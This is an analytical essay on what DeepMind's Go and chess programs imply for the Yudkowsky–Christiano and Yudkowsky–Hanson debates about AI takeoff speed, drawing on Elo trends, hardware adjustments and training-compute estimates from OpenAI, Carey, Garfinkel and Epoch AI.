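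Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on Yudkowsky's description of their disagreement, which was whether AGI will be more like an innovation or more like a measure of performance across a large industry. An innovation can work for the first time on a particular day, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, while an industry's output is the sum of many small improvements and rarely changes suddenly. Yudkowsky expected AGI to be something somebody builds, which then outgrows the rest of the economy. Christiano expected it to resemble computers, cars, solar panels and almost every other technology, and he thought deep learning was already an industry, scaling up increasingly predictably.

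Christiano argued that innovations rarely have large effects at the start. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was an industry. He thought few people had been working on flight because the early versions were of little use. He asked Yudkowsky for examples other than nuclear weapons, which he regarded as the most extreme plausible case. He said that even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

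Yudkowsky replied that the atomic bomb could be made to look ordinary too. He argued that if one measured destruction per dollar across the whole arms industry, instead of destruction per bomb, there would surely be some graph on which nuclear weapons fit the earlier trend. He also said that he expects AGI to be different from earlier technologies, and that if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he would not be much more worried about it than about them. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky did not seem to have any short-term predictions about how AI would be different.

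Readers could reasonably side with Christiano on this point. As a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum summarised Christiano's frustration, Yudkowsky kept saying that AlphaGo should have surprised Christiano, who kept answering that it hadn't particularly and asking what Yudkowsky's view predicted next. The commenter took Christiano to mean that Yudkowsky should either stop treating AlphaGo as a success for his side or offer bets on something similar.

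A weakness of Christiano's position is that low investment could be used to explain away almost any jump after the fact, because the area where a jump occurs will usually turn out to have been neglected. Testing the explanation would require ranking fields by investment in advance and checking whether jumps are rarer in the well-funded ones. Christiano also conceded that AI's ability to improve AI would develop extremely fast if it followed the same pattern as AlphaZero. His case therefore depends on AI research being better funded and more crowded than Go research was, rather than on progress in Go having been smooth.

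### The comparison with chess

Chess is the closest thing to such a test, because programmers had worked on it intensively for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against one another on standard hardware, and found that the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. It jumped by four years' worth in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers at about the same time as Deep Rybka 3, a much stronger program. Grace put the usual rate of improvement from 1985 to 2007 at a fairly smooth 50 Elo points a year.

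When Christiano asked Yudkowsky about the shape of the chess graph, Yudkowsky said he had no strong opinion but guessed that it jumped a bit for Deep Blue, levelled off, and jumped again for DeepMind's programs. AI Impacts' result does not settle whether he was right, because the SSDF's ratings cover programs on standard machines, while Deep Blue and AlphaZero ran on special-purpose chips. The ratings measure what chess programmers achieved as a group, which is the kind of quantity Christiano expects to be smooth.

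AlphaZero's chess results are more informative. At 50 Elo points a year, its lead over Stockfish equaled one or two years of ordinary progress in chess, compared with Christiano's figure of ten years for Go. DeepMind used nearly the same method in both games, so the contrast supports Christiano's claim that large jumps happen where little work has been done. But Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had aimed for simpler, more general code in chess rather than the greatest possible strength. Chess games also end in draws far more often than Go games, which reduces the Elo differences between very strong programs.

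### Was progress smooth inside DeepMind?

A graph of published results can jump just because a company worked in private before announcing its results. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* therefore asks whether there was also a jump within DeepMind, and so how many designs its researchers tried before AlphaGo and how good the second best was. If they discarded a long series of slightly weaker designs, progress was gradual and only the announcement was sudden. If the first program to combine the networks with search was already far stronger than everything before it, there was a real jump in what the technology could do.

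DeepMind's papers give only indirect evidence. Without its value network, the single-machine AlphaGo was about 490 points above Crazy Stone, or two and a half years ahead at 200 points a year. The value network added about the same number of points again. If DeepMind's researchers built AlphaGo in that order, they saw two substantial steps rather than one enormous leap. But these figures come from removing parts of a finished program, and an early version with untuned networks could have been much weaker.

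The evidence is better after October 2015. AlphaGo gained 595 points in the five months before the Seoul match (119 a month) and another 1,119 in the ten months after it (112 a month). These gains are consistent with steady improvement at about seven times the earlier rate, but with only three versions to compare, they are equally consistent with a few sudden jumps.

Smooth progress within the company would support Christiano, who argues that slightly worse AI comes before better AI. Issawiki suggests that it would matter less to the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in an earlier debate about takeoff. On Issawiki's reading, a jump at Go would not trouble Hanson because he sees Go as a narrow technology, unlike a city or a country, which has to do well at many tasks.

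Yudkowsky finds little comfort in this kind of smooth progress. In the transcript with Christiano, he cites the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, built in Chicago, and says that an hour earlier there had been a reactor that could almost do so. Someone looking back at any sudden takeoff could find earlier systems leading up to it. Preparation depends on whether outsiders can see those systems in time, and with AlphaGo they had only the belated news of the Fan Hui result.

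### How long did programs stay near human level?

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) also argued from the Seoul match that human-equivalent competence is a small and undistinguished region among all possible levels of skill, so an AI will usually be either far worse than people or far better. He wrote that the period when programs were about as good as the best human players "was a week in late January."

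Yudkowsky's evidence was the timing of the match. DeepMind had fixed the date in advance instead of waiting until AlphaGo seemed barely good enough. If the human range is narrow, it would have been a coincidence for the program to be evenly matched with Lee that week. During the first game, Yudkowsky had tweeted that he would be most surprised if either side won three games instead of four or five.

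AI Impacts reached a seemingly opposite result. It estimated that Go programs had passed the level of a human beginner by 1987 and took more than 30 years to get from that level to superhuman play in 2017. Before that, they had taken up to 19 years to reach beginner level, counting from Albert Zobrist's 1968 program. The starting point relies on the poor early data that Fotland warned about, but an error of several years would not change the result much.

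Both claims can be true because they concern different ranges of skill. AI Impacts measured the range from beginner to world champion, while Yudkowsky was writing about the region around the best players. A program that beats 6-dan amateurs about half the time is well within AI Impacts' range, and Go programs reached roughly that level four years before the match in Seoul.

A week is too short even for the top of the range. Brundage's figure for Lee Sedol is 3,500. If a program counts as near his level when its chance of beating him is between 9% and 91%, its rating must be between 3,100 and 3,900. AlphaGo was just inside those limits in October 2015, at 3,144, with a chance of about 11%. It was still inside them in March 2016, at 3,739, with a chance of 80%. That fits its four wins in five games against him, although DeepMind used those games in calculating the ratings. AlphaGo therefore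 spent at least five months near the level of one of the best players in the world. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, a program would have taken four years to get from 3,100 to 3,900.

Other programs took longer than AlphaGo to move past professional level. Zen lost 1–2 to Cho Chikun in a match without a handicap in late 2016. In 2017 it won one of its three games against leading professionals from China, Korea and Japan, and in June it won one of two against Chinese and Korean professionals. So Zen was roughly even with professionals for at least half a year, even though its developers could learn from DeepMind's papers.

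Brundage supports the general idea that human skill spans only a fairly small part of the possible range, and some of his evidence comes from Atari games. He found that AI was roughly comparable to people at these games only for a short time around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016, its median score was well above the human level, and its mean score was about six times that level.

Yudkowsky wrote most of his essay after the second game. After Lee won the fourth, he added a note saying that AlphaGo's loss had at least partially invalidated the essay. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that its play was mostly beyond human understanding but included real mistakes that a person could sometimes exploit. He called this stage the Kasparov Window, and wrote that it "may be generally wider than I thought."

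## How much of the gain came from hardware and effort?

AlphaGo had far more hardware than any earlier Go program, and a much larger team built it. The largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 graphics processors (GPUs). In March 2016 Brundage looked for other Go programs that ran on more than about 36 CPUs and found none. He argued that people should adjust AlphaGo's result for hardware, data and effort before taking it as a sign of better methods.

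### Brundage's adjustment

DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, so Brundage could see how much difference the hardware made. The smallest version, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, was rated about 2,200 Elo, and the largest was rated well over 3,000. More hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional strength.

The smallest version of AlphaGo was rated about 270 Elo points above Crazy Stone's 1,929, enough to win 83% of games, although it also had a GPU and slightly more CPUs. Brundage's description of it as only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen understates this lead.

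Extra hardware helped less and less. Going from one GPU to eight, with 48 CPUs in both cases, raised AlphaGo's rating by about 700 points, to 2,890. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on a cluster of machines and was only another 250 points stronger. Brundage's projection for the Seoul match assumed that returns to hardware would persist at higher levels of skill, and he acknowledged that they might not.

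He thought the fairest comparison would be with Facebook's darkforest on equivalent hardware, but Facebook had taken its program offline. Darkforest's largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on a single machine, and the program reached only 5 dan on KGS. This suggests GPUs alone do not explain AlphaGo's lead, though darkforest had only 8 CPUs and one or two developers.

Brundage also wrote that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without tree search. This overstates the power of its networks. According to DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo could beat Crazy Stone without playouts, but not without search.

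He adjusted for data because AlphaGo learned from a large collection of KGS games, which might have improved earlier programs too. AlphaGo Zero later removed this doubt by learning without human games, though generating its own took an enormous amount of computation.

The adjustment for effort is harder to quantify. AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, which made it closer to IBM's Deep Blue project than to anything else in computer Go. Brundage reasoned that progress is expected when that many experts work on a problem, so the result was slightly less impressive than it looked. In his view, comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone meant comparing the best results for a large and a small budget.

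### What the adjustment can and cannot settle

Adjusting for hardware greatly reduces any estimate of how much Go methods had improved. With one GPU instead of a cluster, AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone falls from 1,215 points to about 270. The smaller number is better evidence of whether DeepMind's ideas were a large advance.

But the date of AGI depends on what people actually spend. If a forecaster in 2014 assumed that computer Go would remain a hobby for small teams, AlphaGo was evidence that a large company would pay for a difficult project with no obvious commercial use. That should raise the forecaster's estimate of what companies will pay for more profitable AI. In its 2017 statement, MIRI included money and talent among its reasons for shorter timelines, and those reasons still apply after adjusting for effort.

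Even after his adjustments, Brundage counted AlphaGo as evidence that deep reinforcement learning improves with more hardware and data, and that experts can solve problems previously thought difficult if enough of them try.

He also thought DeepMind's algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman player ten or twenty years earlier, because computers were too slow. If the same algorithms had been introduced ten or twenty years later, they might have gone from amateur to superhuman level in one leap. Performance in a field can therefore jump without a new idea at that moment, if hardware has become cheap while nobody was using much of it. This possibility matters more for takeoff speed than for timelines.

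### Playing hardware and training hardware

Brundage's figures describe the hardware AlphaGo used while playing, not while training. AlphaGo Zero used less hardware than AlphaGo to play, but far more computation to learn the game. It played on four TPUs, chips Google designed for neural networks, and Yudkowsky quoted that figure when arguing about the program.

Most of that computation went into self-play. The 40-day run played 29 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move. If a game lasts about 150 moves, that is roughly 7 trillion simulations, nearly all of which required the network to evaluate a position. Someone who runs the finished program doesn't have to repeat them.

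Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The estimates for the first three programs below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's use of computing power. The figure for AlphaGo Zero is converted from an estimate of 1,860 petaflop/s-days in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018). A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

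| Program | Training computation (FLOP) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition, 2012) | 4.7 × 10^17 | none |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3.8 × 10^20 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 1.9 × 10^21 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 1.6 × 10^23 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero used about 420 times as much training computation as AlphaGo Fan and was 2,041 points stronger. That is about 230 points, or one stone, for each doubling of computation. The extra computation doesn't account for all of the gain, because DeepMind also changed the network design and the learning method.

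The same ratings give a rough idea of how far training can replace search. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, while AlphaGo Fan needed a cluster and a long search to reach 3,144. DeepMind had in effect done most of that search in advance, during training. Search still added more than 2,100 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating.

Later work suggests that a better method could also have replaced much of the spending. By 2020, David Wu's open-source program KataGo had cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go player from scratch by a factor of about 40. DeepMind therefore spent so much because it was early, and its spending is a poor guide to how much computation Go requires.

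Epoch AI's table also lists AlphaZero's training compute as 1.1 × 10^20 operations on 5,064 chips, less than a thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. This is almost certainly too low for all of training. Over the 13 days of the final Go run, each chip would have averaged about 20 billion operations per second, whereas a single graphics card used for AlexNet in 2012 managed about 500 billion. The figure may leave out the self-play games.

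### "AI and Compute"

OpenAI's widely cited *AI and Compute* (May 2018) estimated the computation behind well-known AI results and found that the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. At the earlier rate of one doubling every two years, they would have grown about sixfold.

Where it could, OpenAI estimated training compute by counting the operations in a network and multiplying them by the number of training examples. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use, usually a third. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size matters little in a 300,000-fold increase.

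OpenAI attributed only part of the increase to faster chips, and most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. The largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

OpenAI also listed important results that had needed very little computation. One was the transformer, the network design behind later language models, which was introduced in a 2017 paper. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 as much as AlphaGo Zero, so the size of a training run is a poor measure of how much a result will matter.

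### Did the rise mean that AGI was near?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, argued from the trend that near-term AGI was plausible. Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel each examined his argument in a guest post for AI Impacts, and neither accepted it as it stood.

Carey first asked how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. Hassabis had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but DeepMind used it for other projects too. The final run would also have cost $35 million at Google's public rental prices, but Carey guessed that Google's own cost was a tenth of that.

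Carey calculated that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, after allowing for cheaper chips. Companies would reach a limit of $20 billion after 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the US government would reach 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, after five or six. Much cheaper specialised hardware could extend the trend to about ten years. (His formula confuses years per tenfold increase with increases per year. Correcting it brings the limits for companies and the government forward by up to six months.)

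He then asked which milestones the trend would reach before it ended. One was enough computation to simulate a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood. An AI with that much computation that learned as efficiently as a person from similar data should be able to learn to do what an 18-year-old can. At 10^18 operations per second, the median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected, the simulation would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days. If the trend continued, the largest run would pass that level within 3.5 years.

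AI systems may learn more slowly than people, so Carey added a milestone based on AlphaGo Zero. The program needed about 2.5 million games to overtake AlphaGo Lee. At an hour per game, a person would need about 285 years to play them. Simulating a brain for that long takes 16 times as much computation as simulating a childhood. On the trend, computation would grow by that factor in another 14 months.

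Carey thought AGI could arrive later than the AlphaGo Zero milestone, because general intelligence probably requires more examples than Go does. He thought it could also arrive earlier, because an AGI system could start from existing knowledge and because simulating a brain may be a wasteful way to reproduce what it does. To support the point about knowledge, he noted that the original AlphaGo had used a tenth as many games as AlphaGo Zero. That count excludes the self-play games that trained AlphaGo's value network.

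The larger difficulty is that estimates of the brain's computing speed range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second. At the lowest estimate, a child's brain performs only 200 petaflop/s-days of computation over an entire childhood, and AlphaGo Zero used nine times that to learn one board game. Either the low estimate is wrong or AlphaGo Zero's learning method was far less efficient than a child's. We can't determine which from the amount of computation alone, and we need to know in order to forecast AGI.

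Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. People already knew what AI had achieved by 2018. If they learned that those achievements had taken much more computation than they thought, they should conclude that computation yields less progress than they had believed. They should also expect progress to slow, because nobody can keep increasing spending that fast. He compared AI with drug research, where people treat rising spending for the same output as bad news.

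The size of this effect depends on what a person had assumed. Someone who thought computation had grown sixfold since AlexNet would have credited the period's progress to two or three doublings, when there had been about 18. If computation was the main cause of the progress, each doubling produced only about a seventh as much as they supposed.

Garfinkel acknowledged one way to defend the optimistic reading. If a certain amount of computation is nearly sufficient for AGI, faster growth in computation would bring AGI closer, perhaps from ten years away to five. But OpenAI's data don't show whether such a threshold exists. He thought the data should lead people who already believe in the threshold to expect AGI sooner, but should barely change everyone else's probability of near-term AGI.

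Garfinkel's argument is stronger than the simple inference that more computation means earlier AGI, but it depends on people being able to judge how much AI has already achieved. If AlphaGo Zero's method was a larger step towards AGI than it appeared in 2018, returns on computation were higher than his argument implies.

### The trend after AlphaGo Zero

The 3.4-month doubling time did not last. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only about 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). Had the trend continued, the largest training run would have grown about 550-fold between the two models. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, so companies had not reached Carey's spending limits.

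Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI had combined two trends. In their collection of 123 notable systems, the computation used by ordinary ones doubled about every six months from 2010 onwards. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, large companies trained much bigger systems, whose computation doubled about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the difference to a sharp increase in funding. They picked out the large systems by eye before choosing a statistical threshold, and they warn that other interpretations are possible. The starting point is also somewhat uncertain, because Epoch AI's table includes a language model from December 2014 that used nearly as much computation as AlphaGo Fan.

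Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models to use more than 10^23 operations, over ten times as many as any earlier model. No other model reached that level until 2020, and none of the later models in their dataset played games.

Sevilla and colleagues therefore left both programs out of their main analysis of systems that had set records for computation. Without them, the record doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, and the data fitted a straight line much better. When they are included, the paper's text gives a doubling time of about a year, but the accompanying table gives 8.5 months. Including them makes the trend harder to estimate partly because AlphaGo Zero set such a high record that several later systems no longer count as record-setters.

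So DeepMind's Go programs departed from the trend in spending as well as playing strength. This supports Brundage's case for adjusting the results. It also makes AlphaGo Zero a bad endpoint for a trend line, because ending at an unusually expensive project makes the line look too steep.

Training computation did start growing fast again, mostly in language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, mostly because computation has become cheaper. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That is roughly 3,100 times AlphaGo Zero's total and implies an average doubling time of eight months between the two.

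Grok 4's total is close to Carey's median estimate of 5.7 × 10^26 operations for a human childhood. The trend he extrapolated would have passed that point by early 2022. The AlphaGo Zero milestone is about 9 × 10^27 operations, or 18 times Grok 4's total. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it would reach that milestone in about the first half of 2027, though a company that does not publish its figures could reach it earlier.

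Growth may slow at about the same time. Part of it has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense. Spending is also closer to its limits than it was in 2018, when OpenAI cited the world's trillion-dollar hardware budget as a reason to think that absolute limits were far away. Investment in AI alone is now approaching a trillion dollars a year, according to Epoch AI.

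## What did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero add to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson?

OpenAI used AlphaGo Zero to show how much computation companies had become willing to buy. Yudkowsky was more interested in how simple the program was, because that bore on an argument he had been having with the economist Robin Hanson since 2008.

### The disagreement of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster. Yudkowsky thought one project might "foom", meaning that a few insights into architecture (an AI's basic design, as opposed to what it knows) would let its AI improve itself and get far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours. In 2011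 he guessed that about ten such insights were missing. Hanson expected progress to come from many tools and a large stock of detailed knowledge, which firms across the economy would build up and share, so no project could get far ahead of the rest.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints an exchange about Douglas Engelbart, whom Hanson used to test whether a few key insights are enough to leave everyone else behind. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that a difference in how strongly each improvement feeds into the next explained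 why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

### One company ahead of the rest

In his March 2016 essay on the Seoul match, Yudkowsky wrote that everything about AlphaGo fitted his "local" model. DeepMind had one big insight and jumped far ahead of all other Go programmers, even though it had published how the October 2015 version worked. As far as he knew, it hadn't collaborated with any company selling Go programs, and it used few of the refinements in the best open-source ones. It kept Monte Carlo tree search and mostly started over on the details. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had said in 2008 that AI companies weren't trading components only because AI was still terrible, but they still weren't trading in 2016, after AI had improved.

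Yudkowsky made the same argument about DeepMind's Atari programs. No market had developed with a different firm for each game. DeepMind had ignored what expert players knew because its learning method could more easily learn the skill from scratch.

Yudkowsky also saw AlphaGo as evidence that AI could improve quickly. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky tweeted that it had taken only five months to go from landing one person on Mars to overpopulation, referring to the time between AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. He thought the same might happen with a more general algorithm, with an exciting first result attracting researchers and computing power, and a much larger result following months later.

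Yudkowsky was right that DeepMind bought no Go modules, but he made DeepMind sound more self-sufficient than it was. It took its search method from Coulom, its type of network from image recognition and its training positions from games played by thousands of amateurs on the KGS Go server. Published research and public data also spread knowledge. Other developers learned from DeepMind in turn. About a year after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the Go program Zen came close to beating Cho Chikun without a handicap.

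Hanson's theory would also roughly predict AlphaGo's lead in a field like Go. In 2008 he listed conditions that let the best competitor pull far ahead, including large differences in resources and designs in which a few choices matter most. Both applied when a Google company with a large team competed with hobbyists. To extend the argument from Go to AGI, Yudkowsky needed to show that the same conditions would hold in AGI development.

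Hanson replied to the March 2016 essay by comparing firms with nations. One secret innovation can transform a firm's product. A nation combines the work of many firms, so it grows much more steadily, and it would lose a lot by refusing to share with other nations. AGI in Hanson's sense must be competent at nearly every mental task that matters to an economy, so its scope is more like a nation's. A Go program is more like a single product, so a jump in its performance was not unusual. He asked people who expected a local foom to compile data on software projects and show him a class of AI programs that combined broad scope with unusually large jumps. He thought a local foom was possible but had received too much attention.

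One reader offered data from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. Its human champions had also recently lost to a program, and a paper broke down the roughly 400 Elo points that the program had gained in a year. A couple of changes were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were worth less, which is the pattern Hanson expects. Progress in Go was lumpier, since the value network and the later residual network were each worth several hundred points. But both games are narrow, so neither shows whether a broad system could improve in such large steps.

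Another reader asked why one ambitious team could not be the first to combine many narrow AI programs into a general one. Hanson replied by asking why that team would be so far ahead of others doing the same thing. A third reader questioned his use of the economy as the standard, since an AI might seize power without being able to manufacture anything. This is a good objection to requiring that an AI's abilities be as broad as a nation's, although an AI that could not make anything would still depend on people for chips and electricity.

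### Human knowledge discarded

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that the new program supported him against Hanson in three ways:

- **Knowledge.** As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge was supposed to prevent an AI from improving rapidly in many fields at once. Go players had built up such knowledge over centuries and taught it to children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero discarded all of it and played better.
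- **Components.** Hanson expected an AI for any particular field to need many parts from specialised companies. AlphaGo Zero had one network and no hand-made features. If nobody else could build it, Yudkowsky thought, that was because Google had chips others couldn't get, or because DeepMind was unusually good at using published ideas, or both.
- **Speed.** Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond human players. Yudkowsky's case for foom had relied mostly on AI improving itself, and here something that looked like foom had happened without it.

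DeepMind's experiments partly support the claim about knowledge. The programs did not need human games, but discarding those games was not the main reason for the improvement, since AlphaGo Master had already made most of the gains that followed the Seoul match. The claim about speed leaves out the huge increase in training computation.

Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", and that people are far more general because they do things it doesn't. But he argued that its lack of generality strengthened his case. If AI progress were going to be slow and specific to each field even after someone discovered how to make AI general, progress before that discovery should not look like AlphaGo Zero. He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because he thought the outcome was more extreme than his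 own position.

Yudkowsky would have lost the bet, so he can't claim a successful forecast. AlphaGo Zero can still be evidence for his view if it was even less likely on Hanson's. Hanson denied that it was less likely on his view, and his March 2016 reply supports him, since he had already written there that narrow products can improve in jumps.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed game in which a program can generate its own experience. He answered that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. Hanson's side could now argue only that some facts about the real world are very hard to learn, however fast an AI thinks, and that an AI could not quickly absorb them from people. Yudkowsky wanted them to write down this assumption and watch for evidence against it, because he believed the world would end if it was false.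 One reader defended part of the assumption, arguing that most of what anyone knows comes from other people, and that someone who has never been to China can't work out facts about it without hearing or reading about it.

Other readers tried to compare AlphaGo Zero's learning with humanity's. One assumed that a serious player plays two games a day for 60 years, or about 44,000 games, and that 120 million people have ever played Go. That makes about 5 trillion games, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero's 5 million. Two others replied that counting games leaves out most of how people learn, such as solving Go problems and discussing past games. But AlphaGo Zero played about 110 times as many games as one serious player does in a lifetime. A person can learn from so few games because earlier players have passed on what they learned, and Hanson considers this accumulation of knowledge important.

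They disagree in the same way about human evolution. Yudkowsky credits humans' advantage over chimpanzees largely to a better brain architecture, while Hanson credits the ability to accumulate culture. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, had moved towards Hanson's view after reading Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*. According to McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children score slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most kinds of intelligence test and beat them only at social learning. He asked why a general advantage would be so hard to see at that age. One possible answer is that human brains mature more slowly.

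### One more simple tool

Hanson replied the day after Yudkowsky's essay appeared on LessWrong. He wrote that computer scientists have always had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Sorting algorithms order lists better than any person can, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions using little more than matrix arithmetic. He thought AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition to these tools, but doubted that it was close to the last one anyone would need.

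Hanson also clarified his claim that architecture isn't the key to AGI. He said architecture can matter a great deal in a simple tool with one purpose, but most software combines many tools, and managing the complexity of those combinations becomes the main difficulty. In his view, Yudkowsky's scenario would require a few obvious combinations of simple tools to be enough for almost every job in the economy. Hanson disagreed that they would be enough, but accepted that neither side could easily prove the other wrong. He thought the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems that already do many things, such as the human brain.

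A reader complained that Hanson's reply was "very defensive" and treated AlphaGo Zero as essentially no evidence, arguing that it was at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky. Earlier game programs had needed complicated combinations of parts, and DeepMind had improved play by removing them. Hanson said he was counting the program as one more tool on a list of N, and asked whether it deserved more weight than that. The reader answered that tools differ in power and that this one gave a bigger advantage on a wider range of tasks than earlier ones, but Hanson disagreed.

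Replying to someone else, he compared the discovery of a big tool to a terrorist attack. A large attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but each day without one is slight evidence that they aren't, and over a long period the two may cancel out. Suppose important general tools are discovered at random times, and a person doesn't know whether the average wait is five years or ten. Each discovery doubles the odds in favour of five years, and the passage of ten years multiplies those odds by e^(-1), or 0.37. One discovery in ten years therefore leaves the odds at 0.74 times their starting value, two raise them to 1.5 times, and three to 2.9 times.

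Hanson's argument therefore depends on how many discoveries one counts. Another participant thought AlphaGo Zero was more like a third or fourth data point than a first, because neural networks had already succeeded at image recognition and Atari games. Someone else replied that these successes might all come from one technology that had recently become practical, with researchers trying the easiest applications first. To show a real trend towards simplicity, new designs would have to keep replacing complicated systems at ever higher levels. The calculation also measures only how often tools appear, while Hanson's critic was mainly arguing about how much each tool can do.

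Readers then asked one another what would change their minds. One who leaned towards Hanson named two things that would move them strongly towards Yudkowsky, and Hanson called these a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence:

- a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform;
- long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

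Another reader would take it as evidence for a fast takeoff if differences in people's ability at economically important tasks came mainly from individual trial and error and less from access to human culture. Someone on the other side said they would doubt foom if researchers worked hard on networks that redesign themselves and saw no large improvement.

The best exchange was about what "many tools" means. A defender of Yudkowsky's view pointed out that humans did not evolve one brain module for physics and another for chemistry, so an AI that matched people at one would probably match them at the other at about the same time. Someone replied that a toolbox contains saws and screwdrivers, which a carpenter combines for each job, not one tool for building wardrobes and another for building chests of drawers. A brain made of many specialised parts could therefore be as general as one with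 a single learning method, so human generality alone does not show that Yudkowsky is right.

### What chess and shogi added

AlphaZero settled one disagreement among the readers of Yudkowsky's essay. In October 2017, one of them predicted that AlphaGo Zero's method would work for chess with almost no changes. A sceptic doubted that it could match a conventional program on equal hardware. In chess, counting the pieces is a good guide to who is ahead, and fast search finds most of the tactics. The best neural-network chess program the sceptic knew of was much weaker than its rivals, and they suspected that chess programs would do best with no neural network at all. In December, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish.

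The sceptic called the result impressive but questioned the hardware. They estimated that AlphaZero's four chips performed about 5,000 times as many operations per second as Stockfish's processors. Guessing that each doubling of speed adds 20 Elo points, they calculated that the same advantage would raise Stockfish's rating by about 240 points, enough to score 80% against the original Stockfish, compared with AlphaZero's 64%. This calculation is generous to Stockfish, because AlphaZero's chips were specialised for neural networks and a conventional chess search couldn't have used most of their power.

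Even if the estimate is right, it does not rebut the argument about knowledge. Stockfish improved much as Hanson thinks software does, by combining decades of chess programming with many small refinements. AlphaZero surpassed it after starting from only the rules. Chess is therefore a harder test for Hanson's view than Go, where only small teams had worked on the software. But AlphaZero's lead was small, so chess programmers had got almost as far through accumulated refinements.

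DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so AlphaZero is a general method but not a general system. A participant in the discussion of Hanson's reply had already made this distinction about AlphaGo Zero, saying that the network plays one game while the whole apparatus learns to play games. Hanson can treat the apparatus as one more widely useful tool that people apply to one product at a time. Yudkowsky can reply that entering a new field now takes only the rules and computing power, whereas Hanson expected each field to need a lot of detail of its own. Neither can establish from three board games how many jobs in the economy AI could enter with as little work.

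### From takeoff speed to timelines

Most of this argument is about takeoff. Whether one company can leap ahead of the rest affects who would control AGI and how much warning others would get, but not when AGI will arrive. The claim about human knowledge also bears on timelines, because if an AI needs people to prepare civilisation's knowledge for it piece by piece, AGI has to wait for that work. Yudkowsky gave no date for AGI in his essay.

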